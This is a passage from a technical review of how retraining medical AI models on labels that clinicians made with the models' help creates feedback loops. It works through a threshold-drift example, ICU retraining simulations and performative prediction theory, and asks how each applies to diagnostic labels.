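With w at 0.5, the first assisted labels have a threshold halfway between 1.4 and 1.5, which is 1.45. The second model then works at 1.35, and the labels made with its help have a threshold of 1.425. Each drop is half the size of the one before, and the threshold approaches 1.4. For any w below 1, setting t′ equal to t gives the value at which the threshold settles:

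t = h − wb/(1 − w).

| Adoption weight (w) | Called diseased after 5 generations | After 10 generations | Threshold settles at | Called diseased once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.1% | 1.4 | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 10.9% | 12.7% | 1.1 | 13.6% |
| 0.9 | 12.9% | 18.0% | 0.6 | 27.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | Never | Keeps rising |

The developers' adjustment is 0.1 in every row. When readers keep half of the weight, the total shift is no larger than the adjustment, but still produces a fifth more diagnoses. When they keep a tenth of the weight, the total shift is nine times the adjustment. At w = 1, nothing pulls the threshold back, so it falls by 0.1 in every generation.

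The threshold also settles more slowly when w is high. After n generations, it has covered 1 − wⁿ of the distance to its final value. At w = 0.5 that is 97% after five generations, but at w = 0.9 it takes 22 generations to cover 90%, or about two decades of yearly retraining. In the early years, it is hard to tell whether a threshold will settle. After five generations, the hospital with w = 0.9 calls 12.9% of cases diseased and the one with w = 1 calls 15.9%, and neither could predict from its own figures where its threshold is heading.

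The adjustment b recurs because developers usually use the labels to choose a model's cutoff. A fixed rule such as "catch 98% of the labelled cancers" requires a lower threshold once the labels include milder lesions. The Kentucky registry's developers made this kind of adjustment when they weighted training to miss fewer cancers. A hospital that wants fewer false alarms might do the opposite, making b negative. The threshold then rises, and mild disease gradually disappears from the records.

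### Readers who follow the model

The formula assumes that readers would still use a threshold of 1.5 if someone switched the model off. That assumption may not hold for long. A pathologist who sees the model's suggestions every day may change her idea of what counts as melanoma in situ, and a trainee may have learned only the idea shaped by the model.

Suppose that in each generation the readers' own standard moves towards the threshold in the current labels by a fraction k of the gap between them. Writing g for the gap h − t, the next gap is

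g′ = (w − k)g + wb,

which settles at wb/(1 − w + k). The gap stops changing, but the thresholds don't. In every generation the readers' standard falls by k times the gap, the labels' threshold falls by the same amount, and there is no limit to how far they can go.

When w = 0.8 and k = 0.1, the gap settles at 0.27 and both thresholds fall by about 0.027 per generation. After 30 generations, the hospital calls 30% of cases diseased, compared with 13.6% if its readers had kept to their original standard. When w = 0.5, the thresholds fall by only 0.008 per generation, which changes in guidelines or patients would probably outweigh.

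Suppose the hospital audits its labels every year by asking its readers to re-read some cases without AI. The audit finds a gap that grows to 0.4 if the readers' standard is fixed, but stays near 0.27 if their standard follows the model's. The smaller gap looks better, even though both thresholds keep falling. The disagreement shrinks the faster readers adapt, so agreement between unaided readers and recorded labels is reassuring only if the readers' standard hasn't moved.

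### When the push is zero or random

If b is zero and the first model's threshold matches its readers', the threshold never moves, whatever the value of w. Even complete deference does no harm in that case, because each model learns the same threshold as the one before it.

A single early error has a different effect from a repeated push. Suppose a hospital installs a model trained elsewhere on labels with a threshold of 1.0, and every later model exactly follows its own hospital's labels. If w is 0.8 and readers keep to 1.5, the gap between the labels and the readers shrinks by a fifth each generation and eventually disappears. If the readers instead move toward the labels with k at 0.1, the two meet at about 1.33, so the imported model has a lasting but limited effect. If w is 1, the threshold stays at 1.0 permanently.

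If b instead varies at random from one generation to the next, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, readers with a fixed standard keep the threshold near 1.5, with a typical deviation of 0.06 at w = 0.5 and 0.21 at w = 0.9. At w = 1, the threshold follows a random walk. After 25 generations it is typically about 0.5 above or below where it started, whereas a constant b of 0.1 would have moved it by 2.5.

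A threshold therefore keeps moving in one direction only if something keeps pushing it that way and no independent standard stays fixed. High adoption alone is not enough, and a biased model is not enough either if readers keep their own standard fixed and give that standard some weight in their diagnoses.

### Survivors relabelled as deaths

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop on real hospital records. The data covered 31,269 intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, with 47 measurements per patient. The models predicted death, which occurred in about 10% of stays.

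Death is an outcome and not a diagnosis, but a prediction can still affect it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* had already warned that a prognosis could influence treatment in a way that makes it come true, and that frequent updates could then reinforce it. The simulation works as follows:

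1. The current model makes a prediction for each patient in a new batch.
2. If it predicts death for a patient who survived, the simulation changes the label to death with a probability equal to the clinicians' level of trust. It leaves all other labels alone.
3. The model retrains on the altered batch.
4. The simulation resets the cutoff to give a chosen false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model predicts will die. It calculates this rate from the recorded labels, including the altered ones.

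Labels can change only from survival to death because, as Adam and colleagues reason, a falsely reassuring prediction can't save a patient who would have died anyway. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes a similar argument about tests that predict poor neurological outcomes. When predicting a poor outcome leads to one, the test's false positives look like correct predictions, and any algorithm refined on those records learns them.

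This one-way rule pushes each new model in the same direction, because the real deaths stay in the data and the false alarms are added to them. Among 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive. A model with a false positive rate of 20% wrongly predicts death for 180 of the survivors. If clinicians trust the model fully, the next model learns from 280 recorded deaths, of which nearly two-thirds are false. If those clinicians also copied every false reassurance, the labels would equal the model's predictions, and retraining would change little.

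Resetting the cutoff offsets part of the shift, and the false positive rate rose even more when Adam and colleagues left it alone. But once a false alarm is recorded as a death, it no longer counts as a false alarm, so a developer who sets the false positive rate to 20% on these labels gets a model whose real rate is higher. On test records that the simulation had not altered, the false positive rate under full trust kept rising with the number of updates.

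The rise in false positives did not show up in the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a common measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If retraining raises everyone's score but leaves their order unchanged, the AUC stays the same while more survivors cross the cutoff and become false positives. This happened in a test with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, where the AUC remained stable while the false positive rate kept increasing.

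The problem sometimes shows up in the AUC. Adam and colleagues tested a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on records in order of year. With clean labels, updating the model every year gave a much better AUC than never updating it after 1997. When the loop had altered the labels, the model that was never updated had the better AUC. A hospital whose patients and equipment change therefore has good reason to retrain, but if clinicians follow the model closely, retraining could leave the hospital with a worse model.

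### Clinicians who trust the model less

Adam and colleagues varied trust from 0.5 to 1. Trust resembles the adoption weight of a reader who copies the model on some cases and ignores it on the rest. The false positive rate rose much more slowly at lower levels of trust. The clinicians' own false positive rate, which ranged from 1% to 20%, made little difference. Adam and colleagues describe the benefit of lower trust mainly as a delay that gives users more time to notice a problem. Twenty-odd yearly updates are too few to show whether the rate would have settled, given how slowly the threshold settles at high w in the worked example.

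In another version, the simulated clinicians relied on the model less as its false positive rate grew. This slowed the increase for XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another, but not for the random forest. The random forest's cutoff had risen quickly to keep a rate of 20% on the accumulated and partly false labels, so its false positive rate on the original training data fell and the clinicians trusted it more. Even these clinicians had an advantage over real ones, because the simulation gave them the model's error rate on uncorrupted data.

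The same paper proposes a test for whether a loop exists. When false alarms become positive labels, the model seems to catch a larger share of the positive cases than before its launch. In a trial with XGBoost, 1,000 training cases and an initial false positive rate of 5%, the test detected the loop after 440 new cases, when the real false positive rate was still 5.1%. With only 100 training cases, it detected the loop after 40 new ones, but by then the rate had reached 25%. But in diagnosis, a positive result could mean that the labels are getting better, because a model that helps doctors find cancers they used to miss also raises the share of recorded cancers that it catches.

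The simulation is a worst case in some ways and mild in others. It assumes full trust, which is rare, and changes labels in only one direction, while real diagnostic labels can change in both. Mammogram readers in Nottingham overlooked cancers that the tool hadn't marked. The direction of the overall shift depends on whether readers accept more false alarms or more false reassurances. But every batch in the simulation starts from patients' true outcomes, and the loop overwrites the labels of only some survivors. On artificial data with a simple pattern, that was enough for performance to recover after an initial decline, because correct labels accumulated along with the false ones. An archive of borderline biopsies has no true outcomes to support such a recovery.

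### Which labels the next model learns from

The worked example assumes that each model learns only from the latest labels. Adam and colleagues compared this with other ways of updating a logistic regression model. In some, the model takes a single gradient step, a small adjustment that reduces its error on the chosen data. In others, it refits completely:

| Update | Data used | Rise in false positive rate |
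|---|---|---|
| Single step | Newest batch | Largest |
| Complete refit | Past year | Among the largest |
| Single step | Everything since launch, without the original training data | Steep at first, then close to a complete refit on all data |
| Single step | Everything, including the original training data | Among the smallest |
| Complete refit | Everything, including the original training data | Among the smallest |

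The original training data limit the feedback loop because no model had influenced their labels. Keeping them conflicts with advice from an earlier study of the same hospital, which found that refitting on the past year's data worked best after the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Old records describe patients, equipment and software that the hospital may no longer have. Discarding them helps a model adapt, but also removes the labels that limit the loop.

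Keeping old data can greatly slow the fall in the threshold, as the worked example shows. Suppose that w is 1, so readers contribute nothing, and that each model learns the average threshold of all the labels so far, including the original batch, with every batch the same size. The threshold then falls by 0.1 in the first generation, a further 0.05 in the second, 0.033 in the third and so on. After ten generations it has fallen by 0.29, compared with 1.0 when each model uses only the newest labels. It still never settles, because the original batch makes up a smaller share of the data in each generation.

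Two years later, the same group returned to the question in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Error amplification is their term for a cycle in which a model's errors corrupt later labels and updates reinforce those errors, until the model predicts its own output. Most of their experiments assume that every false alarm becomes a label, as if the model acted without a clinician. The group reused the intensive-care records and added public datasets on income and credit risk.

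One experiment varied the number of new cases in each update between 500 and 2,500. Frequent small updates did no more harm than rare large ones when the model was retrained on all the old data as well, but they were clearly worse when it was retrained on a sliding window, which drops old cases as new ones arrive. Retraining less often is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the original labels. A hospital that keeps them can probably retrain as often as it likes without making the feedback loop much worse.

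### Attempts to slow the shift

A developer can start with a less sensitive model, which corresponds to a smaller b. Developers often choose the cutoff with the best F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On the intensive-care records, that cutoff gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues compared it with a stricter cutoff that gave a rate of 9% and a slightly lower F1 score at launch. After 2002, the models with the stricter cutoff had a better AUC on average, and the largest network also ended with a higher F1 score. In cancer screening, however, a stricter cutoff misses more cancers from the first day.

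Human correction worked better than a stricter cutoff. The team compared two models. The first had a 20% false positive rate, but simulated reviewers corrected half of its errors before they became labels. The second used a stricter cutoff that lowered the rate to 10%, and all of its errors became labels. Both produced about the same number of false labels at the first update, but the first model deteriorated considerably less. Its reviewers caught errors at random, so the data still contained correctly labelled examples of every kind of case it had got wrong. The stricter cutoff removed only the false positives that scored just above the looser one, so those with higher scores still became labels.

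Real readers don't correct a model at random, and the model mostly changes the labels of borderline cases. If most readers defer to the model on the same kind of lesion, the archive will contain few counterexamples, and review is likely to help less than it did in the simulation.

Models that can fit more complicated patterns were more vulnerable. A network with four hidden layers outperformed logistic regression when it had clean labels and enough data, but it deteriorated much faster when the loop ran with a 20% false positive rate, because it could learn the false labels in detail. At a 10% rate, there was no clear difference between them. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to stop a network from memorising its training data, reduced the damage substantially. These networks are tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for modern image models.

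Both papers also tried to clean the labels before retraining. In 2020, Adam and colleagues compared three rules with an ideal version that removed exactly the false labels:

- Discarding every new case that the model had predicted positive came closest to the ideal.
- Discarding positive labels at random, until their share returned to its level before launch, worked nearly as well.
- Discarding the positive predictions with the lowest scores did worse than discarding at random.

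The third rule should have worked if the least certain alarms were the most likely to be false. It didn't, so the models' scores evidently did not reliably identify the wrong labels. The first rule is drastic because it also discards true alarms. If a laboratory dropped every mole that its model had called melanoma, the only new melanomas left for training would be those the model had missed. Dropping predicted positives also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, which suggests that part of the rule's success was specific to these records.

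The 2022 paper tested more elaborate methods, some of which try to identify false labels by measuring whether each case helps or harms the model. On the income data, they found random errors better than chance but had more trouble with errors that came from the model itself. On the credit data, no method found the model's errors better than chance. As with the bone marrow cells, the errors that a model shares with the labels are the hardest to find.

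Discarding predicted positives again did best on the intensive-care records. A method that reweights cases to match a clean validation set came second, but it slowed learning when there was no feedback loop. A correction that economists use for survey answers came third. It adjusts the predicted probabilities for a known false positive rate. Adam and colleagues recommend this correction because it needs few resources and is easy to add. But it requires the false positive rate, which a hospital can measure only against labels it trusts.

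A common check before launch is a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but nobody sees its output. A silent trial can't detect error amplification, because a prediction that no clinician sees can't change a label. The 2022 paper suggests choosing a random fraction of patients and asking clinicians for their opinion before and after they see the prediction, which would measure w directly.

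### When clinicians prevent the outcome

A clinician can also make a correct prediction look wrong by acting on it. If a model predicts that a patient will soon deteriorate and prompt treatment prevents it, the record shows a predicted deterioration that didn't happen. A later model trained on that record learns to rate similar patients as low risk. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* and conclude that updating a risk score that already guides treatment leaves it miscalibrated, meaning its predicted risks no longer match the real ones.

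ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* adds that the comparison held sensitivity at 90%, so the retrained model raised more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. In a second scenario, a hospital was already using a model that warned of acute kidney injury when its first mortality model was built. That mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. One product can therefore contaminate another's training data, and a developer who checks only their own model's history would miss it.

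*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) used clinicians' behaviour to estimate how retraining would affect CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. Clinicians surveyed about 100 consecutive alerts had expected 36 of them, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, which assumed that an alert saved the patient in 10% of cases, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time. Retraining without the patients who had an alert but no event seemed to help.

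These results suggest that the loop moves more slowly with realistic clinicians than in the worst cases, at least when models predict outcomes. They apply only partly to diagnosis, because treatment can prevent a cardiac arrest, but removing a mole doesn't change the diagnosis in the pathologist's report.

### Labels from joint decisions, and from no clinician at all

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) is closer to the case of diagnostic labels. Its motivating example is a company that trains a model on doctors' diagnoses, gives it to the doctors, and trains the next model on the diagnoses they make with it. If the doctors improve on the model's suggestions, each model is better than the last until quality reaches a stable level. If they make the suggestions worse, quality falls to a different stable level. Without the true diagnoses,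 the company can't tell which is happening.

The researchers recruited 1,408 participants online and asked them to solve puzzles by choosing from 18 items to pack the greatest value without exceeding a weight limit. They scored each attempt against the best possible value, which a computer can find. People without suggestions reached 90.9% of that value. With suggestions worth 72% of the best value, they reached 89.4%, and with suggestions worth 92%, they reached 92.6%. The researchers infer that a chain of models would settle at about 92%, even if the first model was poor.

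This is encouraging, but the researchers never ran the chain. They trained the models on perfect solutions instead of participants' answers and tested them side by side. The chain also assumes that each new model reproduces the latest human decisions exactly, which makes b zero. Participants could also see the total value of their own packing and of the suggestion, though some still submitted the worse of the two. A pathologist looking at an atypical mole has no such total, so her corrections are less likely to move the chain towards the truth.

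At the other extreme, no clinician intervenes. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Each later generation was trained on the same images, but only with the previous generation's reports (w = 1). After four generations, the model's detection of fluid around the lungs had fallen from 83% of cases to almost none, and its detection of an enlarged heart had fallen from over 80% to less than 10%.

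Nobody had instructed these models to report less, so the change must have come from the training, most plausibly from a tendency to repeat common phrases. The direction may also differ between findings. The share of images in which the model reported a collapsed lung rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper also classifies about 95% of the final reports as normal and says the model detected only 30% of the real collapsed lungs. The count may include phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The losses for the other findings are clearer, and they show that a threshold can rise as well as fall when no independent reference keeps it fixed.

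The simulations differ mainly in what they assume about clinicians:

| Simulation | What clinicians do | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, 2020 | Accept false alarms at a fixed rate, or less often as the model gets worse | Survivors become recorded deaths |
| Adam and colleagues, 2022 | Accept every false alarm in most experiments | Negative cases become positive |
| Colacci and colleagues | Prevent a fixed share of the predicted events | Correct alarms look false |
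| Sühr and colleagues | Revise suggestions with the same skill in every generation | Labels combine human and model decisions |
| He and colleagues | Play no part | Labels are the previous model's reports |

In the 2020 paper, clinicians sometimes change how much they trust the model, but none of these designs allows the model to change clinicians' own idea of what counts as disease. The simulations therefore leave out the case in which a threshold can keep falling even though clinicians still rely heavily on their own judgement.

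## What performative prediction says about the loop

Each simulation of retraining rests on its own assumptions about clinicians, so it is hard to tell which results hold more widely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that change the data on which developers later train or judge the predictor. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, changes the world instead of describing it. In one of the survey's examples, credit applicants who learn what raises their score in a bank's model can rearrange their finances to suit it, and the model then stops working.

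The theory gives a precise condition under which repeated retraining converges. It does not show that the resulting model is medically sensible, because the model is evaluated only on data that it has already influenced.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, whichever model the developer chooses. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once model θ is in use. In a pathology laboratory, D(θ) would describe the slides and signed diagnoses that accumulate while pathologists work with that model.

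A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ fits a data point z. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Developers can rarely search for such a model directly, because they don't know what data an untried model would produce. Instead, they usually retrain by collecting data while the current model, θₜ, is in use and choosing the model with the lowest average loss on those data as θₜ₊₁. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. No other model would then fit the data collected during its use better, although using a different model might have produced data that were easier to fit.

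Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The data respond only mildly to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about are at most εd apart, where ε is called the sensitivity. The distance between distributions is the average distance one would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
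- The loss is smooth. When the data or the model shift by d, the slope of the loss changes by at most βd.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, like a bowl. A bowl has one lowest point, and the more sharply it curves, the less that point moves when the data change.

Two models that start d apart produce data up to εd apart. That difference changes the slope of the loss by up to βεd, which moves the lowest point by up to βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the distance shrinks toward zero. If ε is γ/β or larger, retraining may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

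### The theorem and the moving threshold

The worked example of a moving threshold fits this framework with a single parameter. Let θ now be the threshold that a developer learns from the current labels, and z the threshold of the next ones. As before, w is the adoption weight, b the developer's adjustment and h the readers' own standard:

z = w(θ − b) + (1 − w)h.

With the squared loss, ½(z − θ)², the best fit is θ = z. Raising θ by 1 raises z by w, so ε equals w. The slope of the loss is θ − z, which changes by 1 when either θ or z changes by 1, so β and γ are both 1. The condition for convergence is then w < 1, as in the worked example.

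The stable threshold is h − wb/(1 − w). At that threshold, z equals θ and the performative risk is zero, so the stable model is also optimal. Yet when w is 0.8, the threshold settles at 1.1 instead of the readers' 1.5, which doubles the number of cases called diseased.

This model is perfect under the theory because the loss compares the learned threshold with the recorded one, which the model has shifted. The readers' own standard, h, helps to determine the labels, but the loss does not reward a model for staying close to it. If a developer kept θ at 1.5, the unaided value, the model would work at 1.4, the labels would come out at 1.42, and retraining would treat the small mismatch as an error. If w were 1 and b were zero, every threshold would be stable and have zero risk, including one at which almost every mole counted as melanoma.

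*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) attributes this gap to the framework, which covers only data collected while some model is in use. Without a "no model" case, the framework can't define the effect of introducing a model. The paper adds that case, which corresponds to h in the threshold example. But h is only the standard of unaided readers, who may call too many or too few lesions diseased.

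Stable and optimal models can also differ, and the optimal one is not necessarily better for patients. Suppose w is 0.5, so the stable threshold is 1.4, and individual labels scatter around the recorded threshold with a variance of θ/10 because readers agree more when the threshold is lower. Retraining still leads to 1.4, since squared loss is smallest at the average label. But the performative risk is lowest at 1.2, where the fit to the average is worse but the scatter is smaller. A developer who found that optimum would move the threshold three times as far from h to get more predictable labels.

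### Correcting for the model's influence

A developer who knows how readers respond can try to undo the shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this the mitigation view, in which developers model people's responses to predictions and adjust for them. In the threshold example, the developer can recover the readers' own standard by subtracting w times the model's threshold from the recorded threshold, then dividing the result by 1 − w. With a recorded threshold of 1.1, a model threshold of 1.0 and w of 0.8, this gives (1.1 − 0.8)/0.2 = 1.5, the correct value.

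However, the correction is sensitive to errors in w. A developer who believed w was 0.7 would calculate h as 1.33, and one who believed it was 0.85 would calculate 1.67. As w approaches 1, the labels contain less information about what readers would have decided alone, so small errors in w cause large errors in h.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trade-off of this kind holds generally, with developers able to learn less from the resulting data the more their model changes the world. The paper distinguishes effects on the training sample from effects on the wider population. In its worst case, the predictions come true in the sample while the opposite happens in the population. An archive of AI-assisted labels resembles that sample, since its diagnoses match the model's partly because readers followed it. The model could agree much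 less well with diagnoses that doctors elsewhere made without it.

Rodemann and colleagues also find that retraining on distorted samples can improve the guarantees on how well a model generalises, which is an argument against discarding all assisted labels. But these guarantees concern the error in predicting whatever the data record, so they could hold for a diagnostic model even if its labels had drifted far from the correct diagnoses. The paper illustrates them with assignments to job training, where the outcome is not a matter of expert opinion.

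### Where the theorem's conditions fail

Strong convexity is unrealistic for most image models because a neural network's loss has many low points as its parameters vary. Two networks with very different parameters can also give the same answers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the distribution depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, so the loss need not be convex in the parameters. This suits diagnosis because pathologists respond to a model's predictions and never see its parameters.

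The theorem is harder to apply when pathologists adapt to the model, because it assumes that D(θ) depends only on the model now in use. If pathologists' own standard has followed the labels for ten years, the same model will produce different labels from those it would have produced at the start, and no single map describes both. The threshold kept falling in this situation even at modest values of w, so a hospital would need to check the assumption before relying on a reassuring result from the theorem.

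Data also change for reasons unrelated to any model's influence on readers. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts. Staff had to screen a median of 19 patients to find each true case in the first year, and 136 from February 2021, after the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group, the figure stayed at about 22.

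*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines the two sources of change using a weight α, which runs from 0, when the data respond only to the model, to 1, when only outside forces matter. For diagnostic labels, the outside forces could include hospitals in the same network that haven't bought the model. Suppose these hospitals supply a fifth of the labels (α = 0.2), and readers at the other hospitals give the model a weight of 0.9. The model's effective weight in the pooled data is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the threshold settles at 1.24 instead of 0.6. A modest share of unassisted labels therefore makes a large difference when adoption is high. These labels help only while the hospitals supplying them keep to their own standard. If that standard changes, for example because guidelines change, the final threshold moves too.

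### Changing the record and changing the patient

In medicine, a deployed model can affect D(θ), the data distribution that results from its use, through two different channels. In the label channel, the model changes the recorded diagnosis without changing the patient's condition. For example, a mole contains the same cells whether the report calls it atypical or melanoma in situ. In the treatment channel, clinicians act on the model's prediction and change what happens to the patient, and the record of that outcome is accurate.

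*Actions Have Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting these effects by experiment, calls the second kind of change outcome performativity. The patient's features and the prediction both affect the outcome, and the prediction has to come before anyone can observe the outcome. Some earlier theory assumes that a prediction can alter the outcome only when it is wrong. Adam and colleagues built a version of that assumption into their simulation, but it doesn't fit a borderline biopsy, where a model's suggestion can change the label even though nobody can establish whether the suggestion was wrong.

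Sühr and colleagues' framework describes feedback through labels, in which the sequence of retrained models stabilizes when the model performs exactly as well as the people who use it. In their puzzle experiment, participants would have improved more if they had followed the suggestions rationally, and the researchers found no benefit from paying for better answers. Motivation alone may therefore not be enough to keep a reader's corrections accurate.

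The label channel should also be easier to measure than the treatment channel, even though most of the medical theory concerns treatment. A laboratory can take a stored slide and ask someone to read it with a different AI output or with none, as Rosbach and colleagues did with tumour-cell counts. Researchers can't go back and treat a patient differently, so measuring the treatment channel generally requires comparing groups of patients.

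### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh argued in 2019 that the more a model improves outcomes through the treatment it prompts, the faster it appears to degrade, because fewer of the patients it rates as high-risk go on to have the predicted event. Refitting the model may then be the wrong response. They recommend including the treatments in the model, along with close monitoring.

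In practice it can be hard to tell success from failure. Vanderbilt also uses a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. In the last year of the study by Davis and colleagues, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have begun to fall. On its own, that could mean better care or a less accurate model. The paper lists feedback from effective interventions among the unsolved problems of model updating.

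Liley and colleagues analysed what happens when a hospital keeps refitting such a score anyway. A high score prompts more treatment, which lowers the recorded risk, so the next score is low. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment, and doctors' response to a score lowers that risk by half the score, in percentage points. The first model gives 40%. With that score in use, the risk drops to 20%, so the second model gives 20%. Doctors then treat less, so the third gives 30%. The next scores are 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle near 27%, where the model correctly predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on its prediction.

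If doctors' response instead cuts the risk by the full score, the score alternates between 40% and 0% indefinitely. Doctors treat the group intensively in one generation and neglect it in the next. Liley and colleagues prove that such oscillation occurs whenever the response at the balance point is at least as strong as the change in the score. They compare it to influenza vaccination, which lowers the number of cases, so that someone reading the new figures naively would conclude that vaccination is no longer necessary.

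Even a stable score may not lead to the fewest bad outcomes. A more accurate fitting method can look worse after launch than the one it replaced because the data have changed in the meantime, so a hospital might reject an update that was an improvement.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) reports the simulation in which retraining lowered a mortality model's specificity. The simulation used data from about 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. In another scenario, a hospital used models for death and acute kidney injury at the same time, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Neither model was retrained. Accuracy fell because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, which made the other prediction out of date.

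The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail on the method. When a warning prevented a death, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to survival, which the researchers call a label inversion. Performance dropped after one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off. The drop was large even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the analysis by Liley and colleagues would suggest. Neither excluding the affected patients nor giving the model a record of which predictions clinicians had acted on fully restored the specificity.

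Prevented deaths may explain only part of the loss, because the simulation also turned 1% of correct "will survive" predictions into deaths, to represent patients who receive too little attention after a low score. The cutoff had to catch 90% of recorded deaths, so even a few deaths among low-scoring patients could lower it and produce many more false alarms. The result is good evidence that retraining can fail badly, but weaker evidence of how much harm successful warnings do by themselves.

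### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Predictions can also bring about what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, count both self-fulfilling and self-negating predictions as performative. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a self-fulfilling example. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't receive it and dies. The next model learns from such deaths and predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

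van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the AUC can improve while this happens. In their example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and it treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

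Suppose, for example, that half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones. When everyone received treatment, 60% of those with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived for six months, giving an AUC of 0.60. After the change, survival falls to 20% among patients with fast tumours and stays at 60% among the others. Overall survival has fallen from 50% to 40%, but the AUC has risen to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

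A rising AUC can equally accompany a benefit. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues set out what a change in AUC means in a simplified setting, where doctors had previously treated either everybody or nobody and the model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature:

| Patients treated under the new policy | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
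| High risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good chance of a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Good chance of a good outcome | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital therefore can't interpret a model's AUC after launch without knowing which patients were treated before. Calibration isn't a reliable sign of success either. If a model's predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start to use it, the model hasn't changed the outcomes at any level of predicted risk.

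### Which results apply to diagnostic labels

The convergence condition applies to both channels because the mathematics is the same whether z records a diagnosis or a death. It depends only on how strongly the data respond, not on the direction of the response. In the label channel, readers move towards the model, so the threshold approaches its final value from one side. The oscillation that Liley and colleagues describe would require readers to move away from the model's advice. Label drift is therefore harder to notice, since a threshold that falls by a few hundredths a year attracts less attention than a risk estimate that jumps between two values.

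The specificity losses that Vaid and colleagues found don't carry over to AI-assisted diagnosis, in size or in cause. Their model got worse because the records contradicted its correct warnings, whereas assisted labels tend to confirm a model's output, right or wrong. Their advice to record when a prediction has influenced care still applies, and it may be more useful for diagnoses than for outcomes such as death. A developer who has that information and the reader's first opinion can estimate w, but when a death is prevented, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise.

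The warning about the AUC also applies here, but for a different reason. If pathologists accept more of a model's suggestions, the new labels agree with the model more often and its AUC on those labels can rise, whether or not the diagnoses have improved. The table of harms and benefits can't be used, because it relies on outcomes that doctors can observe, such as survival. The argument about calibration still applies. If the original model was calibrated against unassisted labels before launch and remains calibrated when compared with assisted labels afterwards, the rate of diagnosis at each score hasn't changed. This comparison works only with the original model, because developers fit every retrained version to the newest labels.

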